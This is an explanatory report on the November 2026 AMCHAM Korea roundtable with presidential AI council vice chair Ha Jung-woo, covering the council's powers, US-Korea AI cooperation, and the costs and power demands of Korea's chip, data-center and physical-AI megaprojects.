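# The November 2026 AMCHAM Korea roundtable with Ha Jung-woo on US-Korea AI cooperation

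## What happened at the roundtable, and who took part?

The American Chamber of Commerce in Korea (AMCHAM) is a business association that represents companies to the Korean and US governments. On Wednesday, 25 November 2026, it held a closed-door roundtable on artificial intelligence at its office in Yeouido, in western Seoul. The guest was Ha Jung-woo, full-time vice chair of the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which coordinates South Korea's AI policy. AMCHAM's chairman and chief executive, James Kim, and representatives of seven American companies also took part. They discussed what American companies could contribute to the Korean government's goal of making the country one of the world's top three AI powers. The purpose was to expand Korea's AI infrastructure and speed up the use of AI in manufacturing, according to *AmCham hosts Korea-US AI talks with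 Apple, AWS and Qualcomm* (Lim, 2026).

An AI data center is a building full of specialized processors that train or run AI models, and engineers measure its size by the electric power it draws. Most of those processors are graphics processing units (GPUs). Physical AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world, as in robots, vehicles and automated factories. AI transformation, or AX, is the Korean government's term for bringing AI into existing industries and public services.

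Korea supplies memory for AI chips as well as buying GPUs. According to AMCHAM Korea, a speaker at a 2025 forum called computing capacity "the fuel" of AI and forecast that clusters would grow from 200,000 to 20 million chips. The speaker put Korea at the center of that growth because of its lead in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to AI processors.

### The course of the meeting

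Ha presented the national AI strategy and the government's main policy priorities. The fullest English account is Lee (2026), *AMCHAM, AI policy chief discuss ways to deepen US-Korea cooperation*. According to 김 (2026), in *하정우 부위원장, 애플·AWS·퀄컴과 머리 맞댔다…한·미 AI 협력 논의*, Ha also explained the government's three-megaproject investment program for semiconductors, AI data centers and physical AI, which had been announced in June.

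The participants discussed how Korea could build more infrastructure, particularly data centers, and become more competitive in semiconductors, AI models and software. They talked about the role of global technology companies and partnerships between government and business that would speed up AI transformation, especially in manufacturing. They looked for areas where Korean and American strengths complement each other. They also discussed AI safety, cybersecurity and international standards as conditions for what Lee calls a trusted AI ecosystem.

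Both principals made short public statements. Kim backed the top-three goal and said that the two countries' strengths in AI technology, semiconductors and advanced manufacturing offered "tremendous opportunities for bilateral cooperation." Kim added that AMCHAM would keep working with the government, through its group of executives, the AI Leadership Council, toward a "predictable, business-friendly policy environment." That phrase is the closest to a demand in the public record, though Kim used it without reference to a specific law or regulation.

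Ha described the three megaprojects as "central to our efforts to accelerate AI transformation" in industry, public services and everyday life, and said Korea would broaden its international cooperation in infrastructure, energy, AI safety and cybersecurity. Most of this repeated Ha's inaugural address of 31 August. 안 (2026) reports in *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 "AI 3대 강국 위해 국가 역량 총결집* that Ha named the same three pillars in that address, promised the same transformation of industry, the public sector and daily life, and spoke of wider international cooperation. Energy stands out because Ha listed it as an area for cooperation, but Lee and 김 do not include it among the subjects discussed. A data center's need for electricity is hard to separate from the question of where to build it.

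The seven companies were:

- Apple, the maker of phones and computers.
- Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, which rents out computing power from its data centers.
- Corning, a materials science company that makes specialty glass and optical fiber.
- Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity firm.
- PTC, which sells software for designing and manufacturing industrial products.
- Qualcomm, a designer of chips, best known for those in mobile phones.
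- UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products for safety.

The list fits the agenda closely. AWS builds data centers, Qualcomm designs chips, PTC works on factories, Palo Alto Networks works on security, and UL Solutions works on testing and standards. The list fits a conversation about GPUs less well, because it leaves out Nvidia, the leading GPU maker, even though the presidential council had held an emergency meeting in mid-November to check GPU supply after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Nvidia reinstated Huang two days before the roundtable. No Korean company is on the list either.

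### How the meeting became public

Nearly everything known about the meeting seems to come from one AMCHAM announcement and one set of AMCHAM photographs. The earliest report, *암참, 하정우 AI전략위 부위원장과 한·미 AI 협력 강화 논의* (황, 2026), appeared on the news site iNews24 at 11:29 a.m. It included the statements of Ha and Kim, the full list of companies and a group photograph, so the participants must have posed before then. *암참, 하정우 AI전략위 부위원장과 간담회…'한미 AI 협력 확대 논의'* (이데일리, 2026) followed at 12:10 p.m. The accounts by Lee, 김 and Lim came out between about 4:00 and 5:15 p.m.

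황 and 김 both present the news as something AMCHAM announced that day. Their Korean versions of Ha's statement match almost word for word, and the English versions have the same content. All the accounts list the topics in much the same order, with infrastructure first, then technology, then manufacturing, and safety and standards near the end. The four longer accounts all credit their photographs to AMCHAM. None of them quotes a participant other than Ha and Kim or describes an exchange between participants, as one would expect if no reporter was there.

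The accounts differ in small ways. The Korean ones give Ha's title as full-time vice chair, while Lee introduces Ha as a senior presidential adviser. They differ more notably on what each country would contribute. 황 writes that participants looked for ways to connect Korea's advanced manufacturing with American AI technology, while 김 writes that both countries have AI technology and manufacturing capacity, and Lee refers to complementary strengths. Whether Korea is described as a source of AI matters somewhat to a government that wants to be an AI power in its own right. But the three writers most likely condensed the same text in different ways, so none of the accounts is good evidence of a negotiating position.

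The reports mention no agreement, sum of money or date for a next step. They do not name the seven companies' representatives or give the length of the meeting. They list the subjects discussed, but not what position any company or participant took on them, or whether Ha and the companies disagreed.

The reports also cite no account of the meeting from the presidential council, though the council has given accounts of other meetings. In December 2025, for example, Im Moon-young, then vice chair, met David Zapolsky, Amazon's senior vice president for global affairs, to discuss the company's investment in AI and cloud infrastructure in Korea. The council itself released the news of that meeting, according to The Korea Times' *Presidential AI committee discusses investment cooperation with Amazon* (2025). The public account of the November roundtable comes from its host, a lobby with an interest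 in making the meeting look friendly and productive. There is no particular reason to doubt the basic facts, which any participant could have corrected, but that interest may have influenced which subjects the host chose to report.

### AMCHAM and how it works

AMCHAM is the largest foreign chamber of commerce in South Korea, according to The Korea Times (2025). Korean companies also take part in its work. Executives of Hyundai Motor Group, Posco Group, Apple and General Motors attended its closed-door roundtable with Industry Minister Kim Jung-kwan in January 2026, according to *Korea seeks continued US investment at AMCHAM talks*, a Korea Herald article by Ha (2026), a reporter who shares the vice chair's surname.

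Chambers of commerce generally get their money from membership dues, sponsorship and event fees. For its AI forum in July 2026, for example, AMCHAM charged members 143,000 won each and non-members 198,000 won, according to AMCHAM Korea's *AMCHAM AI Forum 2026*.

AMCHAM lobbies in both Seoul and Washington, where executives visit officials and members of Congress on a trip called the Doorknock. The 2026 delegation held more than 30 meetings in July, according to The Korea Times' *AMCHAM wraps up Washington mission, launches 'K-Doorknock'*. An earlier delegation, which included Hyundai Motor, Posco, the online retailer Coupang and the IT services company LG CNS, visited the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AmCham Successfully Concludes "Washington Doorknock" ... Emphasizes Need for Korea-U.S. Economic Cooperation*. This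 access probably explains part of AMCHAM's appeal to Korean firms.

In Seoul, AMCHAM usually works through special reports and closed-door roundtables. In March 2026 it published a report on turning Korea into a financial hub, and two weeks later Kim discussed financial regulation and foreign investment with the chairman of the Financial Services Commission (FSC), the Korean regulator. The FSC (2026) published the account of that meeting, but the news more often comes from AMCHAM. When a member of the central bank's monetary policy board spoke at a roundtable, also in March, *U.S. biz lobby discusses economic outlook with BOK board member* (Kang, 2026) quoted the official's growth forecast "according to AMCHAM." The November roundtable followed the same pattern.

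The mild tone of the November reports doesn't show whether there was a sharp disagreement in the room, because AMCHAM has described an earlier meeting just as politely during a dispute. In August 2025, while American business leaders in Korea were campaigning against two bills, one on company law and one on labor relations, AMCHAM held a closed-door roundtable with Trade Minister Yeo Han-koo. Its press release, which The Korea Times quoted, said participants "shared insights" and "offered recommendations" for improving the investment environment.

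Ha was one of several senior guests AMCHAM hosted in the second half of 2026. On 20 August, Michelle Steel, the new US ambassador, had breakfast with a small group of executives at AMCHAM's office. It was Steel's first official meeting with American business in Korea. They discussed the difficulties and opportunities US companies face there and the wish for a more "competitive, predictable and globally aligned" business environment (Nam, 2026, *AMCHAM hosts US Ambassador Steel for 1st business community meeting*). Kim also used the word "predictable" in a statement at the November roundtable. Steel returned in October for an AMCHAM event on security and the economy with General Xavier Brunson, the commander of US Forces Korea (Lim, 2026, *AmCham hosts US envoy, military chief for security, economic talks*).

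The meeting with Prime Minister Han Seong-sook on 11 September was larger. About 200 people came to The Shilla Seoul hotel to hear Han and Kim talk on stage about topics including regulation, foreign investment and Korea's AI industry. A closed-door lunch with executives of major member companies followed. Han asked for investment projects that would benefit both economies and encouraged AMCHAM's members to propose opportunities involving Korean and American companies, according to *PM Han, AmCham seek deeper Korea-US investment ties* (Lim, 2026). The companies had therefore already been invited to propose projects when Ha came to Yeouido, but the reports on the roundtable don't mention any concrete ones.

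### The AI Leadership Council

Kim promised to continue the dialogue through AMCHAM's AI Leadership Council, a group of company executives that has no connection with the presidential council. AMCHAM launched the Leadership Council on 2 July 2026 at its AI forum in the Grand Hyatt Seoul, before about 150 people from government, business and universities. *AMCHAM launches AI leadership council in Korea* (Lee, 2026), a Korea Herald article that AMCHAM reposted, describes it as a "high-level consultative body" for promoting discussion of AI policy and cooperation between government and business. Kim chairs it, and its members include senior executives of Apple, AWS, Qualcomm, JPMorgan and OpenAI.

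The July forum resembled the November roundtable in several respects. Five of the seven companies at the roundtable had speakers at the forum: AWS, Qualcomm, Palo Alto Networks, PTC and UL Solutions. Apple was a named member of the new council, and Corning was neither on the program nor named as a member. A senior official of the Ministry of Science and ICT presented the government's AI plans, much as Ha did later. Reports on the roundtable attribute no position to any company, so the July speeches are the closest substitute for what the companies said there.

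Helen Teixeira of Palo Alto Networks urged companies to prepare their defenses before attackers obtain more advanced AI weapons. The speaker from UL Solutions argued for governance and ways to verify that AI systems are trustworthy, which is close to what the company sells. Alex Kim, PTC's head in Korea, said that how a company's data is structured and connected matters more than how much it has, and that firms must redesign their operations to get the full value of AI. Ryu Young-sang of SK Group, the Korean conglomerate that owns the memory maker SK hynix, gave a keynote on Korea's move from exporting chips to exporting "tokens," the small units of text that AI models read and produce. Ryu meant selling the output of AI systems abroad as well as the hardware.

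AMCHAM Korea listed four themes for the July forum: regulatory alignment, cross-border data flows, infrastructure and industrial AI adoption, and AI risk management with certification. Accounts of the November roundtable mention infrastructure, industrial adoption and risk, but not regulatory alignment or data flows, at least not under those names. Those are the two themes on which American companies and the Korean government are most likely to clash. Perhaps nobody raised them with Ha, or perhaps AMCHAM left them out to keep its announcement friendly. A subheading in 황's article mentions an exchange of views on improving the policy environment, which weakly supports the second explanation.

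There is little public record of the AI Leadership Council's activity between July and November. After the September meeting with the prime minister, AMCHAM named the council as a channel for further cooperation. On 27 October AMCHAM held a workshop for about 100 business leaders and experts on training employees to use AI and managing the risks. A Labor Ministry official introduced a government program that trains young job seekers for particular industries. Google's speaker presented a study of 15 million anonymized interactions between people and the company's AI products, and OpenAI's speaker discussed using ChatGPT to cut repetitive work while keeping data secure and humans in charge. "Having the tools is only the beginning," Kim said. *AmCham stresses workforce training, risk management in AI transition* (Lim, 2026) treats the workshop as an AMCHAM human-resources event and does not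 credit it to the council, though the subject is clearly within the council's field.

According to 황, AMCHAM uses the AI Leadership Council to pass its members' opinions to the government and to continue consultations on AI policy. The accounts of the roundtable mention no policy paper or list of recommendations from it.

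## Who is Ha Jung-woo, and what can his council decide?

The label "AI policy chief", from the headline of Lee's English account of the roundtable, fits Ha only loosely. He is one of three vice chairs of a council that approves plans and coordinates ministries, but the ministries run the programs, and the National Assembly votes on the budget and the laws.

### From Naver to the president's office

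Ha is a computer scientist who joined Naver, which runs Korea's leading search engine, in 2015. Ha led AI research there and worked on HyperCLOVA, the large Korean language model Naver introduced in 2021, and later headed the AI Innovation Center at Naver's cloud subsidiary. In June 2025 the new president, Lee Jae-myung, made Ha the first senior presidential secretary for AI and future planning.

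In that job Ha focused on national strategy, large Korean AI models and sovereign AI, according to 장 (2026), in *[단독] AI 수석에 AWS 이기혁 내정…李정부 'AI G3' 새 판 짠다*. Sovereign AI means that a country controls its own models, data and computing capacity. This matters to American companies because a government that wants its own models may buy fewer from abroad.

Ha left the president's office on 29 April 2026 because the president's Democratic Party wanted Ha as a candidate in the parliamentary by-elections of 3 June. 박 (2026) reported in *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다* that the presidential council's full-time vice chair, Im Moon-young, left on 6 May for the same elections. Im won a seat in the southwestern city of Gwangju. The press had announced in late April that Ha would run in Busan's Buk-gap district. Ha evidently lost, since Korean newspapers afterwards called Im a member of the Assembly and Ha only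 a former secretary. By mid-June they were speculating about Ha's next government job.

### The empty posts

Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and minister of science and ICT, took over the vice chair's duties in May while still running the ministry. He began by reviewing the first quarter's progress on the national AI plan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee*, a machine translation that gets his name wrong. The AI secretary's post stayed empty until the end of August.

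On 17 June 장 reported that the president's office had all but settled on Lee Ki-hyuk, who ran AWS's work with startups in Korea, to fill the post. People in the industry valued Lee's links to global cloud companies, but some asked how a manager from AWS would handle conflicts of interest in a government committed to sovereign AI. *'AI 3대 강국' 외치는데···사령탑은 언제 세울 건가* (유, 2026) reported that by 2 July the office was reconsidering the choice from scratch. It isn't clear that those concerns were the reason, but they give some idea of how Koreans might react if AWS, which came to the roundtable five months later, seemed too closely involved in AI policy.

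Critics of the vacancies objected mainly to the lost time. 유 argued that AI changes so fast that a strategy can be out of date in half a year, and that governments were starting to treat AI models themselves as strategic assets. People in industry and universities told 박 that just keeping things going would not get Korea into the top three, and 박 also reported difficulties with policy and overseas projects. 박 (2026), in *[ET톡] 국가인공지능'성과'위원회*, a September column, added that the government's drive had weakened while American and Chinese developers sped up, citing Anthropic's Mythos and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

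These are judgments rather than measurements, and some large projects, including the three megaprojects, moved ahead in the same months. The science ministry also broke ground on a national AI computing center and started work on a free AI service for the public. Investment on that scale can evidently proceed without a vice chair. Coordination between ministries probably suffered more, and much of that work fell to the science ministry, which was already running the main programs.

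### Three offices for one policy

On 30 August the president's office named Ha vice chair of the council and Lee Hae-min AI secretary. Ha took office the next day. The president's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, cited Ha's expertise and his role in launching the council a year earlier. The idea of bringing Ha back had already drawn complaints about a revolving door, 박 reported in August. Others disliked the number of Naver alumni in AI and digital policy, since Prime Minister Han Seong-sook is a former chief executive of the company.

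According to 장 (2026), in *[종합] "李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*, the government now divides AI policy among three offices. Lee Hae-min, who worked at Google for many years and then sat in the Assembly for the Rebuilding Korea Party, sets priorities among ministries from the president's office. Ha's council brings together companies, universities and research institutes and develops the longer-term strategy. Bae, a former head of LG AI Research, carries out the main programs, including the independent Korean AI model project, GPU purchases and the national AI computing center. The president's office created a separate post of megaproject aide for the big energy and industrial projects and gave it to Lee Won-ju, an energy official.

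The boundaries are less clear in practice. 안 reported that Ha promised in his inaugural address to settle disputes between ministries, which is close to Lee Hae-min's job. People in the industry worried that several offices would review the same project and add steps to each decision, especially if the council went into the details of programs. Ha did so within days, on 8 September, when he criticized both rounds of the science ministry's evaluation of teams building independent AI models and said that experts from the ministry and the council would revise the criteria together (안, 2026, *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요*).

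### How the council works

A presidential decree of 4 September 2025 established the council. It replaced the previous government's committee but kept that committee's resolutions valid and carried over its support team and budget, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Decree No. 35735 establishing National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee* (2025). The council now also has a basis in the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on AI, in force since January 2026. Article 7 of the act covers the council, Article 8 its functions and Article 10 its expert committees (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). A new president can replace a decree but needs the National Assembly to amend an act, so the council is now harder to abolish.

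The president chairs the council. The decree raised its membership from 45 to 50, increased the number of vice chairs from one to three, and made the civilian vice chair's job full-time, according to *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Shin & Kim. Ha holds that job. The council's members include private experts and ministers, and the decree added the ministers of defense, health, environment, labor and small business.

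Below the council, a separate group of chief AI officers brings together vice ministers and deputy mayors. Ha chaired the group's meetings as presidential AI secretary in 2025, while the council was drafting its national plan. If the secretary still chairs them, Lee Hae-min now has more direct access to the vice ministers than Ha does.

Civil servants on loan do much of the council's daily work. On 21 September, the science ministry sent Kim Kyung-man, the head of its AI policy office, to lead the council's support team, according to *'정책통' 엄열·'실행력' 김경만…국가 AI 컨트롤타워 실무 투톱 구축* (김, 2026). Kim had run the independent-model project that Ha had criticized two weeks earlier. The council gains someone who knows the programs well, but it depends on the ministry for senior staff while having to check the ministry's work.

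The council has the formal power to deliberate and resolve, meaning that its members examine and vote on proposals about research and investment strategy, infrastructure such as data centers, and regulatory reform. The decree added the national vision and long-term strategy, coordination among ministries, and checks on whether ministries do what they have agreed to. Shin & Kim saw this as a real change from the earlier committee, which had mostly given advice, and told businesses to follow the council's plans closely.

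The most important document the council handles is the three-year AI master plan. Under the AI Basic Act, the science minister drafts the plan and the council reviews and approves it, according to the Vietnamese Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal's *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025). The current plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회·과학기술정보통신부's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), covers 2026 to 2028 and is in the names of both the council and the science ministry. The draft took three months, about 100 meetings and an overnight debate. The final version, from February 2026, gives each ministry tasks and dates.

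### From a resolution to a purchase

The council inherited a decision to expand Korea's computing capacity. Yoo Sang-im, then science minister, submitted the plan to the earlier committee on 20 February 2025, and the committee adopted it the same day. According to the plan, the country's AI computing resources were far too small for developing high-performance models, and Korean models were more than a year behind the best American ones.

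The vote provided no funding. On 15 April the ministries concerned published *‘국가 AI역량 강화방안’ 후속조치* (관계부처 합동, 2025), a set of follow-up measures to accompany a supplementary budget bill that contained about 1.8 trillion won for AI. The measures earmarked 1.46 trillion won for 10,000 advanced GPUs by the end of the year and scheduled the national AI computing center to open by 2027. The National Assembly passed the supplementary budget on 1 May, and the science ministry took charge of the GPUs and the center. The ministry broke ground on the center in 2026, while Ha's present post had no full-time holder. The committee's role was to give a ministry's plan the backing of the whole government, which presumably helped when the ministry asked for money.

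Sometimes the president starts the work instead. On 26 September 2025 a battery fire in a state data center in Daejeon put 709 government systems out of action, and full recovery took 95 days. On 28 September President Lee ordered the council to redesign the state's information systems from the ground up and report back. A council task force worked on the problem, and the council itself wrote the resulting plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), dated 25 February.

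### Projects with deadlines

Ha has criticized national plans for not reaching the places they are meant for. After touring Gangwon province and the cities of Daegu and Pohang in October, Ha told a forum at the National Assembly on 26 October that industry in the regions would decide whether Korea's AI transformation succeeded. 조 (2026) reported in *하정우 부위원장 “AI 대전환 성패는 지역이 좌우”* that Ha had found enthusiasm in the regions, but also a gap between centrally designed policies and what arrives on site. According to 박's column, Ha had already learned something similar about unequal access to AI from the election campaign. PTC would face the same gap if it tried to reach factories through a program designed in Seoul.

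On 6 November Ha presided over a plenary meeting of the council for the first time. Ha announced that the council, which had organized itself around standing subcommittees, will now run task forces for its main projects, each with a defined product and a deadline, according to 김 (2026), in *하정우 부위원장, 국가AI전략위 '프로젝트 중심' 체질 개선…"기한 내 성과 낸다*. About 60 people attended, including government and private members, and seven new task forces were approved. Deadlines make it easier to see who is late, but they don't let Ha overrule a minister who misses one, so Ha would have to persuade the minister or go to the president.

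The meeting also approved a framework for AI legislation. The current Assembly had received 477 bills that mention AI in about 29 months, a monthly rate more than four times that of the previous Assembly. Under the framework, ministries should consider amending the AI Basic Act or another existing law before they write a new one (박, 2026, *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*). The framework also calls for filling legal gaps in defense, giving businesses more predictable rules and responding immediately when AI causes harm.

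Ha said the purpose was consistency, so that companies can predict the law and the public can feel safe (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화*). He had therefore accepted the principle of predictability before AMCHAM's James Kim raised it at the roundtable. But the framework is guidance for ministries, so members of the Assembly can still introduce whatever bills they like.

### What Ha could offer the companies

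At the roundtable, Ha could listen to the seven companies and offer them some help inside the government. He could take a complaint to the responsible minister, propose a subject for the council's agenda, ask a task force to consult company experts, press a ministry to keep its bill in line with the framework, or raise a problem with the president. 박's column describes Ha as an expert who has the president's full confidence, which may matter more than anything in the decree.

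Ha had no authority to promise a subsidy, a GPU order, a government cloud contract, a power connection for a data center or a change in the law. Other bodies control the funding. In September, for example, the science ministry set out how it would use 250 billion won of support for the free AI service in 2027. The budget ministry must also approve budget requests before the Assembly votes on them. Even a resolution on AI strategy needs the approval of the council, of which Ha is one member.

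Ha's stated aims also give the companies some guidance. At the September briefing, Ha said the government should supply laws, institutions and budgets, while companies do the work and invest in research and development. Ha also said Korea wasn't acquiring AI data centers to go into the rental business. The goal is to be an "exporter of intelligence," with an industry that runs from electricity and memory chips to AI models and the control of factory robots. AWS is in the rental business, so it would have to show Ha what a new data center adds to that chain. Qualcomm may have an easier case to make, because Ha also wants to diversify Korea's AI supply chain, according to Financial News' *AI policy shifts from strategy to execution* (2026).

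## What are the three megaprojects, and can they be built?

The three megaprojects that Ha presented at the roundtable are mostly private investment plans. The government has grouped them under one name and promised to help with power, water, land and permits. President Lee Jae-myung announced the program on 29 June 2026 at Cheong Wa Dae, the presidential compound in Seoul, alongside the chairmen of Samsung Electronics and SK Group. Companies have started work on some parts, but others had no completion date when Lee announced them, and SK hynix has made its largest new investment conditional on demand.

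### Chips

The biggest item is a new chip cluster in the southwest, where Samsung and SK hynix each plan to build two chip factories, or fabs, for 800 trillion won in total. That is $603 billion at the 1 December 2026 rate of 1,326.1 won to the dollar (The Korea Herald, *S. Korean won weakens slightly against US dollar*, 2026). *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants* (Kim, 2026) gave a much lower dollar figure for the same plan in June, when the won was weaker.

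The money also has to cover the suppliers and skilled workforce around the fabs, according to *서남권 800조원 등 전례 없는 투자"⋯반도체·피지컬AI·AI데이터센터 대도약* (안, 2026). All four fabs will make memory chips. Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, named the city of Gwangju as the candidate site for Samsung's two fabs, while SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, named no location. Neither company gave a completion date. Chey said SK hynix took nine years to establish its main cluster in Gyeonggi Province, which surrounds Seoul. At that pace, the southwestern cluster would be ready around 2035.

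Extra memory should come sooner from Yongin, south of Seoul, where the government wants the companies to finish their planned fabs early. The last fab in the national industrial complex would open seven years earlier than planned, and the last one in SK hynix's complex would open in 2033 instead of 2045. The government expects the faster schedule to double Korea's memory capacity within five years.

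The central Chungcheong region will specialize in packaging, the step in which manufacturers stack and connect finished chips. Planned investment there totals 81 trillion won ($61 billion). Samsung's share includes 56 trillion won for high-bandwidth memory plants in Cheonan and Onyang, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Key facts on South Korea's three chip and AI 'mega projects'* (2026). A further 30 trillion won or more over 15 years will go to next-generation memory, defense chips and chips that run AI inside devices.

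### AI data centers

SK, GS and Naver plan to build 8.4 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centers by 2029, all outside the capital region. SK would build 5 GW, the energy and construction group GS 2.4 GW, and Naver 1 GW. The three expect to spend about 550 trillion won ($415 billion). In a second phase, SK would expand from 5 to 15 GW by 2035, bringing the total to 18.4 GW.

The first phase alone is about four times as large as Korea's total data center capacity in 2024. At least 325 data centers were running there that year, with an estimated combined capacity of just over 2 GW, according to 손 (2026), in *수요 불분명 '3대 메가' 데이터센터, 35년까지 9배 확장?*.

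The government also hopes the buildings will create customers for Korean suppliers of power equipment, cooling systems and neural processing units (NPUs), processors designed for AI. It wants Korean NPU makers to win business in inference, which means running AI models after they are trained. The plan includes a very large test site where suppliers can try out their products together before exporting them.

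### Robots and other physical AI

The physical AI project starts from Korea's existing factories. About 1,500 organizations belong to the M.AX Alliance, including robot makers, AI developers and manufacturers. They are supposed to develop robots for particular industries and put at least 1,000 a year into workplaces. "Data factories" for ten industries will collect the examples that robots learn from, so that Korea depends less on foreign robot models.

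Korea also makes too few of its own robot parts. The plan funds research on sensors, robot hands and actuators (the devices that move a robot's joints) and aims to train 10,000 specialists in five years. Hyundai Motor will build a robot foundry (a plant for producing robots in volume) and a parts complex at Saemangeum on the west coast, according to Caixin Global's *South Korea Bets on Chips and AI in Sweeping Industrial Push* (2026). In the southeast, the government will help makers of car and appliance parts switch to robot parts.

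The industry ministry wants Korea to be among the world's top three in AI robots, while the president's office wants it to be the top physical AI power by 2030. Both targets are hard to check against the plan, whose clearest number is 1,000 robots a year. Unlike the other two projects, this one has no widely reported investment total.

### Who pays, and what the state supplies

The companies will pay for most of the program. *정부-SK·GS·네이버, AI 데이터센터 지역별 구축 박차* (박, 2026) reports that SK, GS and Naver will use their own money and raise more from outside investors. Chey said SK expected to invest an average of more than 100 trillion won a year in Korea over the next decade. Some accounts describe the arrangement differently. The president's office wrote that the data center companies had "collectively invested KRW 550 trillion", when they had only announced plans to. Herald Corp describes the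 government as the investor, in partnership with the three companies.

The state's main contribution is infrastructure. The Ministry of Climate, Energy and Environment promised the southwestern chip cluster 6.3 GW of electricity and 650,000 tons of water (presumably per day), according to The Korea Times. *韓 대도약 전환점"…서남권 800兆 반도체·AI센터 띄운다* (여, 손 and 이, 2026) reports that the government also plans electricity prices that vary by region and a special tariff for AI data centers. Lee promised to oversee the projects personally, with an officer inside Cheong Wa Dae, a post Lee Won-ju now holds. The chip projects also have a special committee under the president and a separate budget account.

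The proposed 2027 budget includes 21.3 trillion won ($16 billion) for the three projects, according to *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* (Jun, 2026). That is under 3 percent of the nearly 821 trillion won total, though spending on grids and waterworks will continue for years.

Choi Ki-young, a former science minister who supports the program, called for a law that would let the state recover companies' excess profits or demand shares in them, so that the public gets something back for its money (정, 2026, *경부선→웨스트윙 '3대 메가 프로젝트'…안착하려면*). He wanted the law in place early, because it would come too late once it was clear who stood to gain.

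### Why the totals differ

Newspapers reported totals from 1,350 trillion to 4,700 trillion won for what looked like one program. The figures cover different sets of plans.

| Total in won | In dollars, 1 December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,350 trillion | $1.02 trillion | The southwestern chip cluster and the first phase of data centers |
| 1,558 trillion | $1.17 trillion | The government's own total for the three megaprojects |
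| 2,500 trillion | $1.89 trillion | Probably SK's long-term plans for chips and data centers, plus Samsung's southwestern fabs |
| 4,700 trillion | $3.54 trillion | All the domestic investment that Samsung and SK have planned, in Samsung's case up to 2040 |

Edaily's total of 1,350 trillion won is the sum of 800 trillion and 550 trillion. The official figure, in *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (Theresia, 2026) on the government's website, is 208 trillion won higher. Chungcheong's 81 trillion won probably explains part of the difference, and the robot projects may explain some of the rest.

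The 2,500 trillion won total is harder to break down. *AI·반도체에 2500조… ‘대한민국 대도약’ 시동* (박, 2026) lists about 1,000 trillion won for data centers and 1,100 trillion for chips, which match SK's long-term plans. The remaining 400 trillion equals what Samsung intends to spend on its two fabs in Gwangju. If the total is the sum of these SK and Samsung plans, it leaves out GS and Naver but includes SK projects that run well past 2029.

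최 (2026), in *삼성·SK, AI·반도체 4700조 투자...3대 메가프로젝트 시동*, attributes the 4,700 trillion to Samsung and SK hynix. BTW Media's *South Korea launches 576bn AI chip and data centre programme* gives 2,655 trillion for Samsung and 2,100 trillion for SK, which add up to 4,755 trillion. Samsung's share includes its existing base at Pyeongtaek, robots and batteries, according to Argus Media's *S Korea’s Samsung, SK unveil $2.3 trillion chip plans* (2026). BNN Bloomberg, citing a regulatory filing, reports 2,450 trillion for Samsung, and it isn't clear why this differs from BTW Media's figure.

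The 1,558 trillion is the best figure for the program itself. It is nearly twice the government's 2027 budget, but the companies would spend it over many years. The 4,700 trillion is too high an estimate of what the June announcement added, because it includes projects that Samsung and SK were already building.

### What 550 trillion won would buy

The first phase would cost about 65 trillion won ($49 billion) per gigawatt, based on 550 trillion won for 8.4 GW. 박, 안 and Herald Corp all give both figures for the first phase. A different report in The Korea Times gives 550 trillion won as the cost of 18.4 GW by 2035, which would be only 30 trillion won per gigawatt. That report probably merged the two phases, since SK alone expects to spend about 1,000 trillion won on its 15 GW, or 67 trillion won per gigawatt.

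The cost is in line with projects elsewhere. OpenAI and its partners announced their Stargate data centers in the United States at $500 billion for 10 GW, or $50 billion per gigawatt. The match is partly due to the exchange rate, since the Korean figure was about $42 billion at June's rate.

GS's entire 2.4 GW campus could cost up to 120 trillion won ($90 billion), or 50 trillion won per gigawatt, including GPUs and memory chips, according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking* (2026). The facilities account for 30 trillion won of the total, so about three-quarters would pay for chips and other equipment. Suppliers generally price GPUs in dollars, so a stronger won makes the project cheaper for GS. A GPU shortage could leave GS with expensive empty buildings.

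GS's estimate also implies that SK and Naver would spend about 72 trillion won per gigawatt on their combined 6 GW. SK and Naver may plan to buy more expensive chips, or the companies may include different things in their estimates. Either way, the 550 trillion won figure is a rough sum of separate corporate estimates.

### Power and water

Data centers run day and night, so nearly all their demand adds to the grid's peak. Korean electricity demand peaked at about 97 GW in August 2024. At full load, the first phase would add nearly 9 percent to that peak, and all 18.4 GW would add 19 percent.

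The fabs need a great deal of power too. *메가프로젝트 전력수요 38GW 더 는다…김성환 “전력은 국가 안보자산”* (이, 2026) reports that the government and its electricity planners expect the megaprojects to add about 38 GW of demand and use 260 terawatt-hours a year. That is more than 40 percent of the electricity Korea generated last year. The figures imply that the new fabs and data centers would run at about 78 percent of full load on average.

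Planners raised their forecast of peak demand in 2040 to as much as 165 GW, up to 26.8 GW more than they had forecast a few months earlier, according to *메가프로젝트發 전력수요 급증…2040년 최대전력 165GW까지 높인다* (이, 2026). The increase is smaller than 38 GW, perhaps because the old forecast already included some of the chip plants. The planners now have to rework the national electricity plan, including the mix of renewables, nuclear power and gas, and the routes of new transmission lines.

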